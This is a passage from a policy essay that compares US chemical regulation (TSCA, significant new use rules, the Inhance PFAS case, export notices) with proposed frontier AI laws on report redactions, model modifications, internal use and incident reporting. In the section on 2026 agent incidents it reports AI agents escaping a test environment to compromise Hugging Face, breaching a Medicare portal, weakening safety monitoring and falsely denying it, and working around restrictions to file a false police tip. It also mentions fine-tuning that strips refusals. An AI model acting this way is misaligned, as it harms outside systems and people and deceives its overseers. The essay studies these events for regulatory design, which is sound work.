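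The state laws are weaker in one respect. California's requires the developer to keep the original for five years but not to send it to the state. It allows redactions on similar grounds and requires the developer to publish a description and justification of them, as far as it can without revealing the secret. New York's law, as the governor signed it in December 2025, allowed "appropriate redactions" without requiring a published reason. Amendments in 2026 rewrote it to resemble California's and appear to have added that requirement. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares an earlier draft of FRONTIER with the state laws and finds their reporting duties very similar, so the wording of these redaction clauses could easily become the national standard.

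### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR, an outside group, see more of its research than most companies would, and the result shows how much of what experts see can fail to reach the public. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that its models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

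Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could accelerate other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redacted evidence covered intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

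The main evidence left in public is an index of benchmark scores, from which METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could conclude that the pace of progress had barely changed or that it had nearly tripled. To choose between those views, the reader has to rely on METR's judgment of redacted evidence that nobody outside can check. METR itself was not certain what all of that evidence meant, because much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

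METR had secured one useful protection, the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. This is how the public knows that the November assessment differs from METR's earlier work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that, with exceptions it noted, it had not relied on important redacted information.

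A company can also mislead readers by publishing a simplified conclusion. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. The public wording was technically defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to a factor of 2.

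*UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for either the full assessment or a reason for each redaction. TSCA requires roughly the same of a chemical company. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), gave one reason for all the redactions, that the material was commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other developers.

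Under TSCA's questions, some of the redactions would have been easier to justify than others. Anthropic could easily have justified withholding a description of a new training method, because a rival could copy it. An estimate of how much algorithms had improved is a harder case. Rivals who learned that a large gain was possible would know it was worth looking for, but Anthropic could perhaps have published the estimate as a range, as TSCA allows for production volumes. The secrecy claim about bottlenecks may be the weakest, because whether anything is likely to slow AI's improvement matters a great deal to the public, and a short answer need not reveal how the company works.

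### The developers' case and the critics' reply

Developers can argue that publishing a trade secret permanently destroys its value, whereas a regulator that was too cautious can publish later. They also have a safety argument that a solvent maker lacks. If competition between AI companies is dangerous, publishing one company's methods helps the others catch up and speeds up the race. Every extra copy of a sensitive file, including the regulator's, is also another target for spies.

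Strict rules might also reduce what outsiders learn. Anthropic did not have to give METR access, and a company that expected everything to be published would probably refuse access or write less down. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He also urged Congress to subpoena the rest.

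Critics reply that the company decides what counts as harmful and benefits from that decision. The argument that a disclosure "could accelerate other developers" would justify hiding almost any interesting result in AI research. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, so even the outside expert had a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic conceded in its letter to Byrne that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

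Byrne replied the same day. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that there was a case for keeping the material out of print but argued that this did not rule out showing it to his committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. On this point he is right. Anthropic's reason is a good one for not publishing a training method, but it does not explain why officials who must keep the method secret should not see it. (Whether a committee of politicians can keep a secret as well as a regulator with criminal penalties for leaks is a fair question, but Anthropic did not raise it.)

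### When the safety study is the dangerous part

Substantiation, expiry dates and sample audits should work for AI without much change. TSCA's rule that safety studies are public is harder to copy. A toxicity study usually reports what dose of a chemical causes harm, such as liver damage in rats, which helps people avoid that harm. A biology test of an AI model may contain the exact questions that led the model to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, along with its answers. Publishing that study in full would make those instructions available to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

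Some results are dangerous to publish only for a while. If testers find a way around a model's safeguards, the details are useful to criminals until the developer fixes the weakness. After that, they can be published to help other developers. Publication can also ruin a test, because once the questions are public, developers may train their models on the answers, deliberately or by accident, which leaves a good score meaning very little.

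Copying TSCA could also reveal less than its supporters expect. The act counts a study's underlying data as part of the study, which would seem to make most of METR's evidence public. But it also protects manufacturing processes, and a developer could plausibly describe almost everything about training as one.

### A workable rule

The regulator should see everything. Its staff could read the most sensitive files on the developer's premises, which would reduce the risk of leaks. Outside verifiers should have the same access and be allowed to take notes, as long as the notes are kept somewhere secure. People defending a hospital or a power grid against an attack that uses a model should be able to get the relevant details immediately and do the paperwork later, as a poison center can with a chemical.

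The law should also list facts about safety tests that a developer can never hide from the public. These would include who the testers were, which version of the model they examined, how long they had, what kinds of harm they looked for, and the results on a coarse scale, such as "little help", "some help" or "serious help" with a biological weapon. Disclosing that a model gives serious help may attract people who want it, so the regulator could briefly delay publishing that result while the developer adds safeguards. Prompts, transcripts and technical details could stay secret.

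The developer would answer TSCA's questions separately for every other passage it withheld. It would also have to state whether it was protecting its business or preventing harm, because the two kinds of claim should expire differently. Ten years is much too long for a commercial secret about a frontier model, so those claims should lapse after one year unless the developer renews them with fresh reasons. Instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous as they age, so the regulator should review claims about such dangers every year but keep them in force if an official misses a deadline.

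The checking need not take many people. Forty new models a year with 25 redactions each would produce 1,000 claims. Reviewing a random quarter, at half a day each, would take one official about six months. A developer with ten unjustified redactions would escape notice with a probability of only

0.75^10 ≈ 6%.

If a developer caught making an unjustified secrecy claim only has to publish what it should have published anyway, it may as well claim everything is secret and see what the regulator misses. One clearly unjustified claim should therefore lead the regulator to check all of that developer's claims, at the developer's expense.

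Verifiers could deal with the kind of simplification that Anthropic's August report contained. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A verifier with both versions can judge whether the public one leaves a fair impression, and the law should require the verifier to publish that judgment. Readers would still have to trust the verifier, and a regulator that forced publication would sometimes wrongly reveal a secret that a company had spent years developing.

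## Changes after release and use before it

A safety file describes a product as it was when the company filed it. For a chemical, much of that description stays accurate. A solvent that the EPA cleared in 1990 is the same molecule today, although people may use it in ways nobody had in mind then. But a developer can change an AI model itself, sometimes every few weeks, and keep the same name. The developer's staff may also have used the model for months before anyone outside the company could.

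### Significant new use rules

TSCA deals with changed uses through the *significant new use rule*, an EPA rule that requires a fresh notice before anyone puts a known chemical to a specified new use. For example, the EPA might clear a degreasing solvent for sealed machines but worry that someone will put it in spray cans. It must consider the change in exposure, the likely production volume, and how companies will probably make, distribute and dispose of the solvent, according to EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5*. The agency then proposes a rule that names spray cans as a significant new use, takes public comments and issues a final version.

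From then on, a company that wants to sell the solvent in spray cans must notify the EPA at least 90 days ahead. The agency reviews the notice much as it would review a new chemical, and the company has to wait for a finding.

These rules also close a gap in the EPA's orders. An order on a new chemical binds only the company that filed the notice, so a second manufacturer could ignore the restrictions. The EPA therefore usually follows an order with a rule that treats any company's departure from those restrictions as a significant new use. AIHA's *EPA Publishes Multiple Significant New Use Rules* (2025) describes proposed rules for 89 substances. Under these proposals, the absence of certain protective measures would count as a significant new use.

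A proposed rule could lead companies to start a use quickly so that they can call it an existing one. The EPA prevents this with a cutoff date, which was 3 November 2025 in one set of proposals, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Proposes 90-Day Alerts for New Chemical Uses*. Anyone who started a listed use on or after that date would have to stop when the final rule took effect, then file a notice and wait.

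Companies rarely file these notices. The EPA received 100 of them between June 2016 and April 2025, about 11 a year, out of 2,694 notices of all kinds. The rules may work mainly as bans, because most companies would rather stay within the existing restrictions than wait for a review that will probably add more. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the agency had made only 13 "not likely" findings that year by the middle of 2026, and that every other completed review had found a possible risk. But some users may not file because they don't know that a rule applies to them. Sellers must tell their customers, and the EPA flags the affected chemicals in its inventory, but a buyer may not know a chemical's identity if the maker keeps it secret.

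### Inhance Technologies

Inhance, a Texas company, has treated plastic containers with fluorine since 1983. The treatment forms a barrier that stops the contents from leaking out. It also creates PFAS, a family of very long-lasting chemicals, some of which may cause cancer and harm children's development. Inhance treats about 200 million containers a year, many of them for pesticides, fuel and cleaning products, according to PEER's *Judge rejects enviro push for EPA ban on some forever chemicals production*. (PEER is an environmental group that helped trace the contamination to the company.)

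The EPA proposed a significant new use rule for certain PFAS in January 2015 and finalized it in July 2020. The rule exempted ongoing uses, but only if companies had told the agency about them. Inhance had not, because it did not know that its process made PFAS. The EPA did not know either; the agency says it learned in September 2020 that a mosquito pesticide contained PFAS, and later traced them to the container (EPA, 2024).

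In March 2022 the agency told Inhance that it was violating the rule. That December, Inhance filed notices for nine PFAS but denied that the rule covered it. A year later the EPA found that three of the nine presented an unreasonable risk and that the other six might. It ordered the company to stop making all nine. Inhance said the order would bankrupt it.

The case depended on the meaning of "new". Inhance said a new use was one that had not existed before, while the EPA said it was one the agency had not known about. On 21 March 2024 the Fifth Circuit sided with Inhance and vacated the orders. Wilson (2024) gave two main reasons in *Inhance Technologies, L.L.C. versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*.

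The first was the statute itself, which requires notice "before" manufacture and requires the EPA to consider "projected" volumes and "reasonably anticipated" methods, all of which concern the future. Section 6 of TSCA separately covers chemicals already in use and requires the EPA to weigh the costs of a restriction. On the agency's reading, the EPA could avoid weighing those costs whenever it discovered an old process.

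The second reason was fairness. The EPA's lists of industries that the rule might affect had left out fluorination. As Wilson saw it, Inhance could have known to claim the exemption only with "extraordinary intuition" or the help of a psychic. (One of the three judges agreed with the result but did not join the opinion.)

The court gave the word its ordinary meaning, and a company shouldn't lose its business because it failed to respond to a rule that didn't seem to concern it. But the ruling gives a harmful process more protection the longer it goes unnoticed. Industry used to bear much of the burden of telling the EPA about existing uses, and Beveridge & Diamond's *What's New?* concludes that the ruling moved some of that burden to the agency. The firm represented Inhance, but its conclusion seems right.

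The court's ruling still allowed the EPA to use section 6, and even Inhance conceded that it could. Environmental groups petitioned for a ban under that section in April 2024. The agency granted the petition in July and said it would start by asking for information, such as the number of treated containers and what could replace them. Two of the groups sued to make it move faster. A district court held that publishing a request for comment satisfied any duty the EPA had to act within 180 days, according to ELR's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Zeldin* (2026).

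On 1 May 2026, more than five and a half years after the EPA learned of the contamination, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case without deciding whether the EPA was moving fast enough. Dickinson Wright's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Proposed Expansion Of Associational Standing* (2026) explains that the groups had no members to sue on behalf of, and that the court refused to count their staff, board and supporters in place of members.

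An AI law could easily run into the same problem. Imagine that a tester finds in 2028 that a model on sale since 2026 can break into hospital networks. The model has had this ability since its release, so under a law written like TSCA, the developer could argue that nothing had changed. The statute should require a review when a dangerous ability is discovered, no matter when the model acquired it. The court's concern about costs would still be fair, so the regulator should consider the customers who already depend on the model and give the developer time to fix the problem, unless the danger is urgent.

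### How a released model changes

Developers, and often their customers, can change a model's weights through further training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service for less than 20 cents. Afterwards, the model complied with nearly any harmful request.

A model can also become more dangerous while its weights stay the same, for instance when someone gives it a web browser, an email account or permission to run code. Using more computation at run time can also make it more capable, as it did with o3, and a customer may be able to do this by changing a single setting.

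Developers can also make silent updates, which users may not notice because the product keeps its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023 on the same questions. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said that the update had looked good in its pre-launch tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and that it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

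### What counts as a modification

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a new report when it released a model with a "substantial modification". The U.S. House text defines this as a significant change in how the model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model in a new way, releasing weights and adding a feature.

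That covers new tools well, but an update that made a model much better at hacking without adding a feature might not count as a change in how the developer deploys it. The developer might still owe a report if the result was a "new" model, but the bill does not define "new", so developers may argue over the word as Inhance did. The definition of a change is also somewhat circular, because a change counts only if it calls for a risk assessment, and large developers would design their own process for deciding when it does. The new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write criteria, which could fix most of these problems.

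The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use computation instead. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third as much training compute as the original model did. The s1 experiment, which taught an open-weight model to reason with 1,000 examples, shows how high that is. The original model had 32 billion weights and its makers reported training it on 18 trillion tokens, so its training took about

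6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.8 × 10^13 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

The extra training ran for 26 minutes, or 1,560 seconds, on 16 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. It used at most

16 × 1,560 × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 operations,

nearly 50,000 times less than the guideline's threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes even less. The Commission had a sensible reason for setting the threshold high, since thousands of small companies adapt models for harmless purposes and could not take on a developer's duties. But the guideline will miss almost every modification that matters for safety.

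The original developer's updates count as part of the same model under the guidelines. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, the developer should update its safety report if changes in training, tools or run-time computation undermine its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. This is probably the best available trigger, because it depends on how the change affects the risk. Its weakness is that the developer decides whether the reasons still hold.

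### Would a list of new uses catch more?

An AI regulator could copy the significant new use rule and list the uses that need a fresh notice, such as controlling a power station, working on live computer networks without a person's approval, or running more than a set number of agents. The table compares such a list with the FRONTIER and Commission tests.

| Change | FRONTIER's "substantial modification" | Commission's one-third guideline | List of new uses |
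|---|---|---|---|
| Developer adds web browsing | Yes | No | Yes, if listed |
| Developer's update improves hacking but adds no feature | Unclear | No | No |
| Customer trains away the refusals | Only when the developer first offers such training | Almost never | Yes, if running without safeguards is listed |
| Customer buys far more run-time computation | Perhaps, if it is a new feature | No | Yes, if the list sets a limit |
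| Electricity company lets the model control a power station | No | No | Yes, if listed |

The list would catch more than the other two tests, mainly because it could bind customers. Those tests cover changes to the model or to the developer's product. An electricity company that connects an existing model to its control room changes neither, and the developer may not know about it.

The EPA's proposals for the 89 substances suggest that running a model without the safeguards it had when the regulator reviewed it should count as a new use. This may be the most useful entry on such a list, because the regulator could then catch many dangerous changes without foreseeing each one. A developer that switched off a misuse filter to save money would have to notify the regulator, and so would a customer that let agents work without the human approval the regulator had assumed in its review.

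But a list of uses would not catch the update that improves hacking, because customers would go on using the model as before. The regulator would still need quick capability tests for each update. Writing a list also requires the regulator to foresee uses, and it takes time. The PFAS rule took five and a half years from proposal to final version, longer than most models stay on sale. "Control of infrastructure" is also much harder to define than a spray can, since it might or might not include a model that drafts maintenance schedules for a power company.

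Some customers will already have started a listed use by the time the rule comes out. The EPA exempts such uses, but Inhance shows that this exemption can protect a dangerous one. Customers already using an AI model in a listed way should be able to continue but have to file a notice within, say, 90 days. Many of them will be using the model safely and will resent the paperwork.

### Use before release

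Under TSCA, a company doesn't have to notify the EPA when it makes small quantities of a chemical only for research. It may make no more than it reasonably needs, a qualified person must supervise the work, and the company must warn the people who handle the chemical about any risks it knows of. Some exemption like this is unavoidable, because a chemist can't test a new compound without first making it.

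Outside research, though, TSCA requires notice before commercial manufacture rather than before sale. A company that makes a new chemical as an ingredient for its own products normally has to file a notice even if the chemical never leaves the factory, because workers and neighbors could still come into contact with it.

The AI bills are looser about use before release. The U.S. Senate bill S.5616 defined "deploy" as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. It provided for some safety testing and security standards during development, but a developer could have used a model internally for years without triggering a review. FRONTIER's definition likewise requires access by a third party, and it excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

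FRONTIER covers internal use in other ways. Large developers would have to address it in their published frameworks. They would also have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months, unless the two sides agreed on another schedule. But a company could start using a model internally the day after sending one summary and not mention it until the next.

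### The 2026 agent incidents

According to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access navigating privacy and cybersecurity risks*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that an AI agent had broken out of its test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion five days earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, said the test involved a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, and was meant to measure their maximum hacking ability.

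By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later it described two incidents in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

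A review at release would probably not have prevented these incidents, because OpenAI's prototype was not on sale and Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for months. In both cases the trouble came from what each company's own tests let the model do. The Hugging Face case is especially awkward for supporters of premarket review, because the models were taking the kind of test a regulator would demand. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* quotes an Australian data scientist, Geoff Webb, who worried about what the same systems could do for a malicious user. His concern is a good reason to test hacking ability before release, but a law that required more of these tests without rules for containing them could cause more break-ins.

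Release still matters, because it gives millions of strangers access to a model that only the developer's staff and agents could use before. A review at release is therefore in time to prevent some harms but too late for others. The natural response is to add an earlier check, but it can't come before the first use, because testing a model requires running it. The SAFE AI Act, which would have the government test models before internal use, would face the same problem.

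A rule modeled on TSCA could treat research on an unreleased model differently from other uses. A developer could run a new model for research without filing a notice, as long as it kept the model off the internet, had qualified staff watching and ran no more copies than the tests needed. Before connecting the model to the internet or using it for ordinary work, such as writing its own software, the developer would file a short notice and wait a few days. The notice would list the systems the model could reach and the people who could stop it.

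This would have drawbacks. Some hacking tests need realistic targets, and a test in a sealed environment may underestimate what a model can do. Developers also use new models to help build the next ones, so even a week's delay would slow their research. I would not want a full approval process, which could take months, at this stage, but a week's delay seems reasonable to make sure somebody has checked the security measures.

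### Reporting harm after release

Section 8(e) of TSCA requires companies to tell the EPA when they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk to health or the environment. The agency generally expects a report within 30 days, and much sooner for an emergency such as a spill. The EPA also applies this duty to research chemicals, so a chemical that is exempt from premarket review can still be subject to incident reporting.

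For many years, some companies did not report what they knew. The EPA alleged that DuPont had known since 1981 that PFOA, one of the PFAS later found in Inhance's containers, could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. DuPont settled that and related claims in 2005 for $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million in environmental projects, without admitting liability. Companies submitted more than 10,000 overdue reports in the early 1990s, when the EPA offered to limit penalties for those that came forward.

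Pesticide companies have a similar duty, with deadlines that depend on how serious the harm is. They must report a human death within 15 days but can collect minor cases and report them in batches, up to five months after the first case. The reports sometimes contain too little detail to be useful. The EPA received tens of thousands of reports about Seresto, a flea collar, including many about dead pets. When it reviewed the deaths, it often could not tell whether the collar had caused them because the reports left out important information.

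Even good reports help only if someone reads them. In October 2025 the EPA announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 section 8(e) reports, which had grown over the previous four years (EPA, 2025). Staff marked 920 as high interest and sent them to the relevant parts of the agency. The reports without secrecy claims were already on a public website, but nobody had made sure that the officials who needed them knew they were there. The EPA now sends automatic alerts to about 65 staff.

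AI developers would have less time to report than chemical companies do:

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| TSCA | Evidence of a substantial risk | Generally 30 days |
| FIFRA | Possible harm from a pesticide | 15 days for a human death; up to five months for minor cases |
| California's frontier AI law | Critical incidents, mostly involving injury, death or catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
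| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (bill) | Critical incidents, including loss of control without any harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The FRONTIER report could contain as little detail as the flea-collar reports. It would have to give only the date, the reason the incident was critical and whether internal use was involved, unless the Under Secretary required more by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review every report but would have no deadline. The workload should be manageable. If ten developers each reported 19 incidents a year, the office would receive 190, which two people could read and follow up.

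### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an online portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was at least 63 days (June 30 to September 1), while FRONTIER would allow three days.

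It is less clear that FRONTIER would have helped. The developer would report to the US Department of Commerce, but the bill's reporting sections do not require it to notify the owner of the system its model broke into. The bill also does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that an agent pursuing its assigned task was never out of control, no matter how badly it behaved. An AI law should therefore name unauthorized access to someone else's computers as a reportable incident and require the developer to tell the victim before the regulator. The victim could then change passwords and check for missing data while the developer writes its report.

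A short reporting deadline also does not make detection faster. FRONTIER's 72-hour deadline would start running only when the developer had learned enough to believe that an incident had occurred. Philadelphia's police objected to a two-month delay in both detecting and reporting the false murder tip. A company that must report only what it finds has a reason not to look for incidents, just as chemical companies had a reason not to test their chemicals.

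Developers should therefore have to keep records of what their internal agents do on outside systems and check them at least weekly. The deadline for reporting a problem should run from the date when a proper check would have found it. Keeping and checking these records is fairly easy for internal agents, because the company owns them, but harder for customers' agents, whose records may contain medical files or legal advice. Automated checks for signs of a break-in would intrude less than having staff read everything, but they would miss some incidents.

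## Control at the border: shipped chemicals and downloaded models

The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal belonged to an American company, and Australian officials had no chance to inspect it on the way in. Foreign chemicals normally have to pass through customs, so chemical law can make someone inside the country responsible for each shipment.

### Importers and their representatives

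TSCA treats importing a chemical the same as making it, according to EPA's *Importing and Exporting New Chemicals*. A company that wants to bring in a new solvent from Japan must file a premanufacture notice and wait for a finding, as it would if it made the solvent in Ohio. The EPA explains that the importer must also certify, for each shipment, either that the chemicals comply with TSCA or that the law does not cover them. Customs officers refuse entry until they have the certificate.

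The certificate is only a signed statement, and officers cannot analyze every drum. An importer may not know what is in a mixture because the foreign supplier keeps the recipe secret. Under the EPA policy in the eCFR (the online code of US federal regulations), an importer who tried hard to find out and kept the documents may get a smaller fine if the shipment turns out to be illegal.

REACH also makes the importer register the chemical, which can again require a manufacturer to share a secret formula with its customers. Article 8 therefore lets a foreign manufacturer appoint an *only representative*, a person or company in the EU that registers the chemical and takes over the importers' duties. An Indian pigment maker can then keep its formula from its German customers, who no longer have to register the pigment, and regulators can hold someone in the EU responsible. Under a similar rule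 in the EU AI Act, a foreign developer of a general-purpose model must appoint a representative in the EU before offering the model there, although open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

The rules on exports are looser. TSCA mostly exempts chemicals made only for export. For chemicals under certain rules and orders, the EPA must notify the importing country, according to EPA's *Importing and Exporting Chemical Substances*. The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty in force since 2004, requires a similar notice when a country exports a chemical it has banned at home. For an agreed list of hazardous chemicals, the exporter also needs the importing country's *prior informed consent*, meaning that its government knows the danger and has agreed to accept the chemical.

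### Banned at home and sold abroad

These notices have not stopped the trade. In 2024 European companies planned to export 122,000 tonnes of pesticides containing chemicals that the EU bans on its own farms, according to Unearthed's *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises to end it* (2025), an investigation by Greenpeace UK's journalism unit and the Swiss group Public Eye. That was 50% more than in 2018, mainly because the EU had banned more pesticides in the meantime. More than half of the total was for low- and middle-income countries. (The figures come from export notices, and one large company told the journalists that it had shipped well below its authorized amount.)

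One of the exports was cyanamide, which makes vines and fruit trees bud earlier. The EU banned this use in 2008 because of the danger to farmworkers. The German company Alzchem planned to export 6,700 tonnes in 2024, some of it to South Africa. Alzchem said its distributors trained the users, but vineyard workers in the Western Cape told Unearthed they had sprayed it without training. A government's consent does little to protect workers if nobody enforces the safety rules.

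Manufacturers reply that Canada, Japan and the United States have capable regulators who allow many of these products. They are right that countries can reasonably disagree, since a pest may do more damage in one climate than in another. This argument is weaker for countries whose regulators lack the staff to check how farmers use the product.

Companies have found ways around national export bans too. France banned these exports in 2022, but the law covered finished pesticides, not their undiluted ingredients. French authorities approved about 5,400 tonnes of exports through that gap in 2024. Denmark's environment ministry told Unearthed that companies also avoid national bans by sending the product to another EU country and exporting it from there.

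### One study for 45 countries

Testing a new pesticide costs about €21.5 million, so manufacturers do not want to repeat the tests for each country. They usually don't have to, because of *Mutual Acceptance of Data*, a system adopted in 1981 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If a laboratory follows the OECD's test guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice, all 38 members and seven other countries must accept the study. Each government still makes its own decision, so the EU and the United States can read the same study of a fungicide and disagree about whether to allow it.

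OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* puts the net savings of its chemical safety program at about €309.5 million a year, roughly two-thirds of it from pesticides. The estimate assumes that companies bring 11 new pesticides a year to an average of 3.5 regions, and that without the system each further region would reject 35% of the data:

11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 35% ≈ €207 million.

The 35% comes from a survey of manufacturers, who benefit from the system, though the OECD considers it conservative. Even if regulators would have rejected only 10%, the saving on pesticides would be €59 million, about seven times what the whole program costs.

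The system depends on governments trusting one another's inspectors. OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* shows that a country's data must be accepted abroad only if its laboratory inspections have passed an OECD evaluation. Chile and Luxembourg are among the countries that have not passed, so they must accept foreign data while other countries may refuse theirs. This gives countries a good reason to build an inspection program that can pass.

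### The same model, hosted and downloaded

On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the company had promised to publish the weights by 4 November. At first the model was only *hosted*, meaning that customers used it over the internet while Moonshot kept the weights.

A government can act against a model hosted abroad by fining the developer, ordering internet providers to block the service and telling app stores to remove it. Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But determined users could still reach the service through a foreign connection, and the authority's order did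 not affect the weights of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download.

Kimi has about 3 trillion weights, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. At one byte per weight, copying it over a fast office connection of a billion bits a second takes

3 × 10^12 × 8 ÷ 10^9 = 24,000 seconds,

or less than seven hours. In 1937 FDA inspectors could recover unused bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide because every bottle was in one place. A downloaded model can be on thousands of machines by the end of the week, and each owner can copy it again without anyone noticing.

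The developer therefore has to deal with any danger before release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured Kimi's ability to write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. This precaution was sensible but voluntary, and someone with the weights may be able to train some of the ability back in.

Running Kimi is harder than copying it. At one byte per weight, just holding the model in memory takes about 38 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compression would reduce that number, but most people who want to use a model of this size will have to rent computers, which gives governments some control even after the weights are public.

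### What a 90-day national review would gain

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the benchmark scores of closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi was 93 days behind the best public closed models, and Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The table shows what a 90-day review of a new American model would change if Kimi's developer, or a similar one, kept to Kimi's 93-day lag. Day 0 is when the American company would have released its model without the review.

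| Case | American hosted model available | Foreign open-weight equivalent available |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Day 0 | Day 93 |
| Review; foreign developer works independently | Day 90 | Day 93 |
| Review; foreign developer can start only by copying the released model | Day 90 | Day 183 |
| Government refuses release; foreign developer works independently | Never | Day 93 |

If the foreign developer works independently, the review delays the American company's hosted model by 90 days but does not delay the foreign open-weight model, so the American company's lead shrinks from 93 days to three. Refusing the hosted model altogether keeps its abilities from the public for only 93 days. If the foreign developer relies on distillation from the American model, the review delays both models. Reality is probably between these cases, since developers do their own research and also learn from rivals.

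The calculation leaves out how many people would use each model. A popular company's hosted model can reach millions of people on the first day, while an open-weight model as large as Kimi spreads more slowly because it is expensive to run. Stopping the American release could therefore prevent a lot of misuse in those 90 days. But the American company can watch for misuse and block customers, which nobody can do for someone who runs Kimi on their own machines. A refusal might push some users from the supervised model to the unsupervised one.

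It also leaves out what defenders do with the time. If hospitals and software companies get the American model on day 0 while the public waits, they have three months to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. Without a review, they would have no head start over attackers who use the hosted model. Three months is useful for fixing software but far too short to develop a new vaccine.

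The 93-day figure is uncertain. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, cites a Mozilla study that found a longer gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the gap with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular period of AI development. Two models with the same average score can also differ in how dangerous they are, especially if one developer has removed some of its model's hacking ability.

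For hosted models, these numbers support a review much shorter than the gap. A 30-day review would still give defenders a month's head start and leave the American company about two months ahead of its foreign rival. However, testers would have less time to find a hidden ability.

### Controlling chips and rented computers

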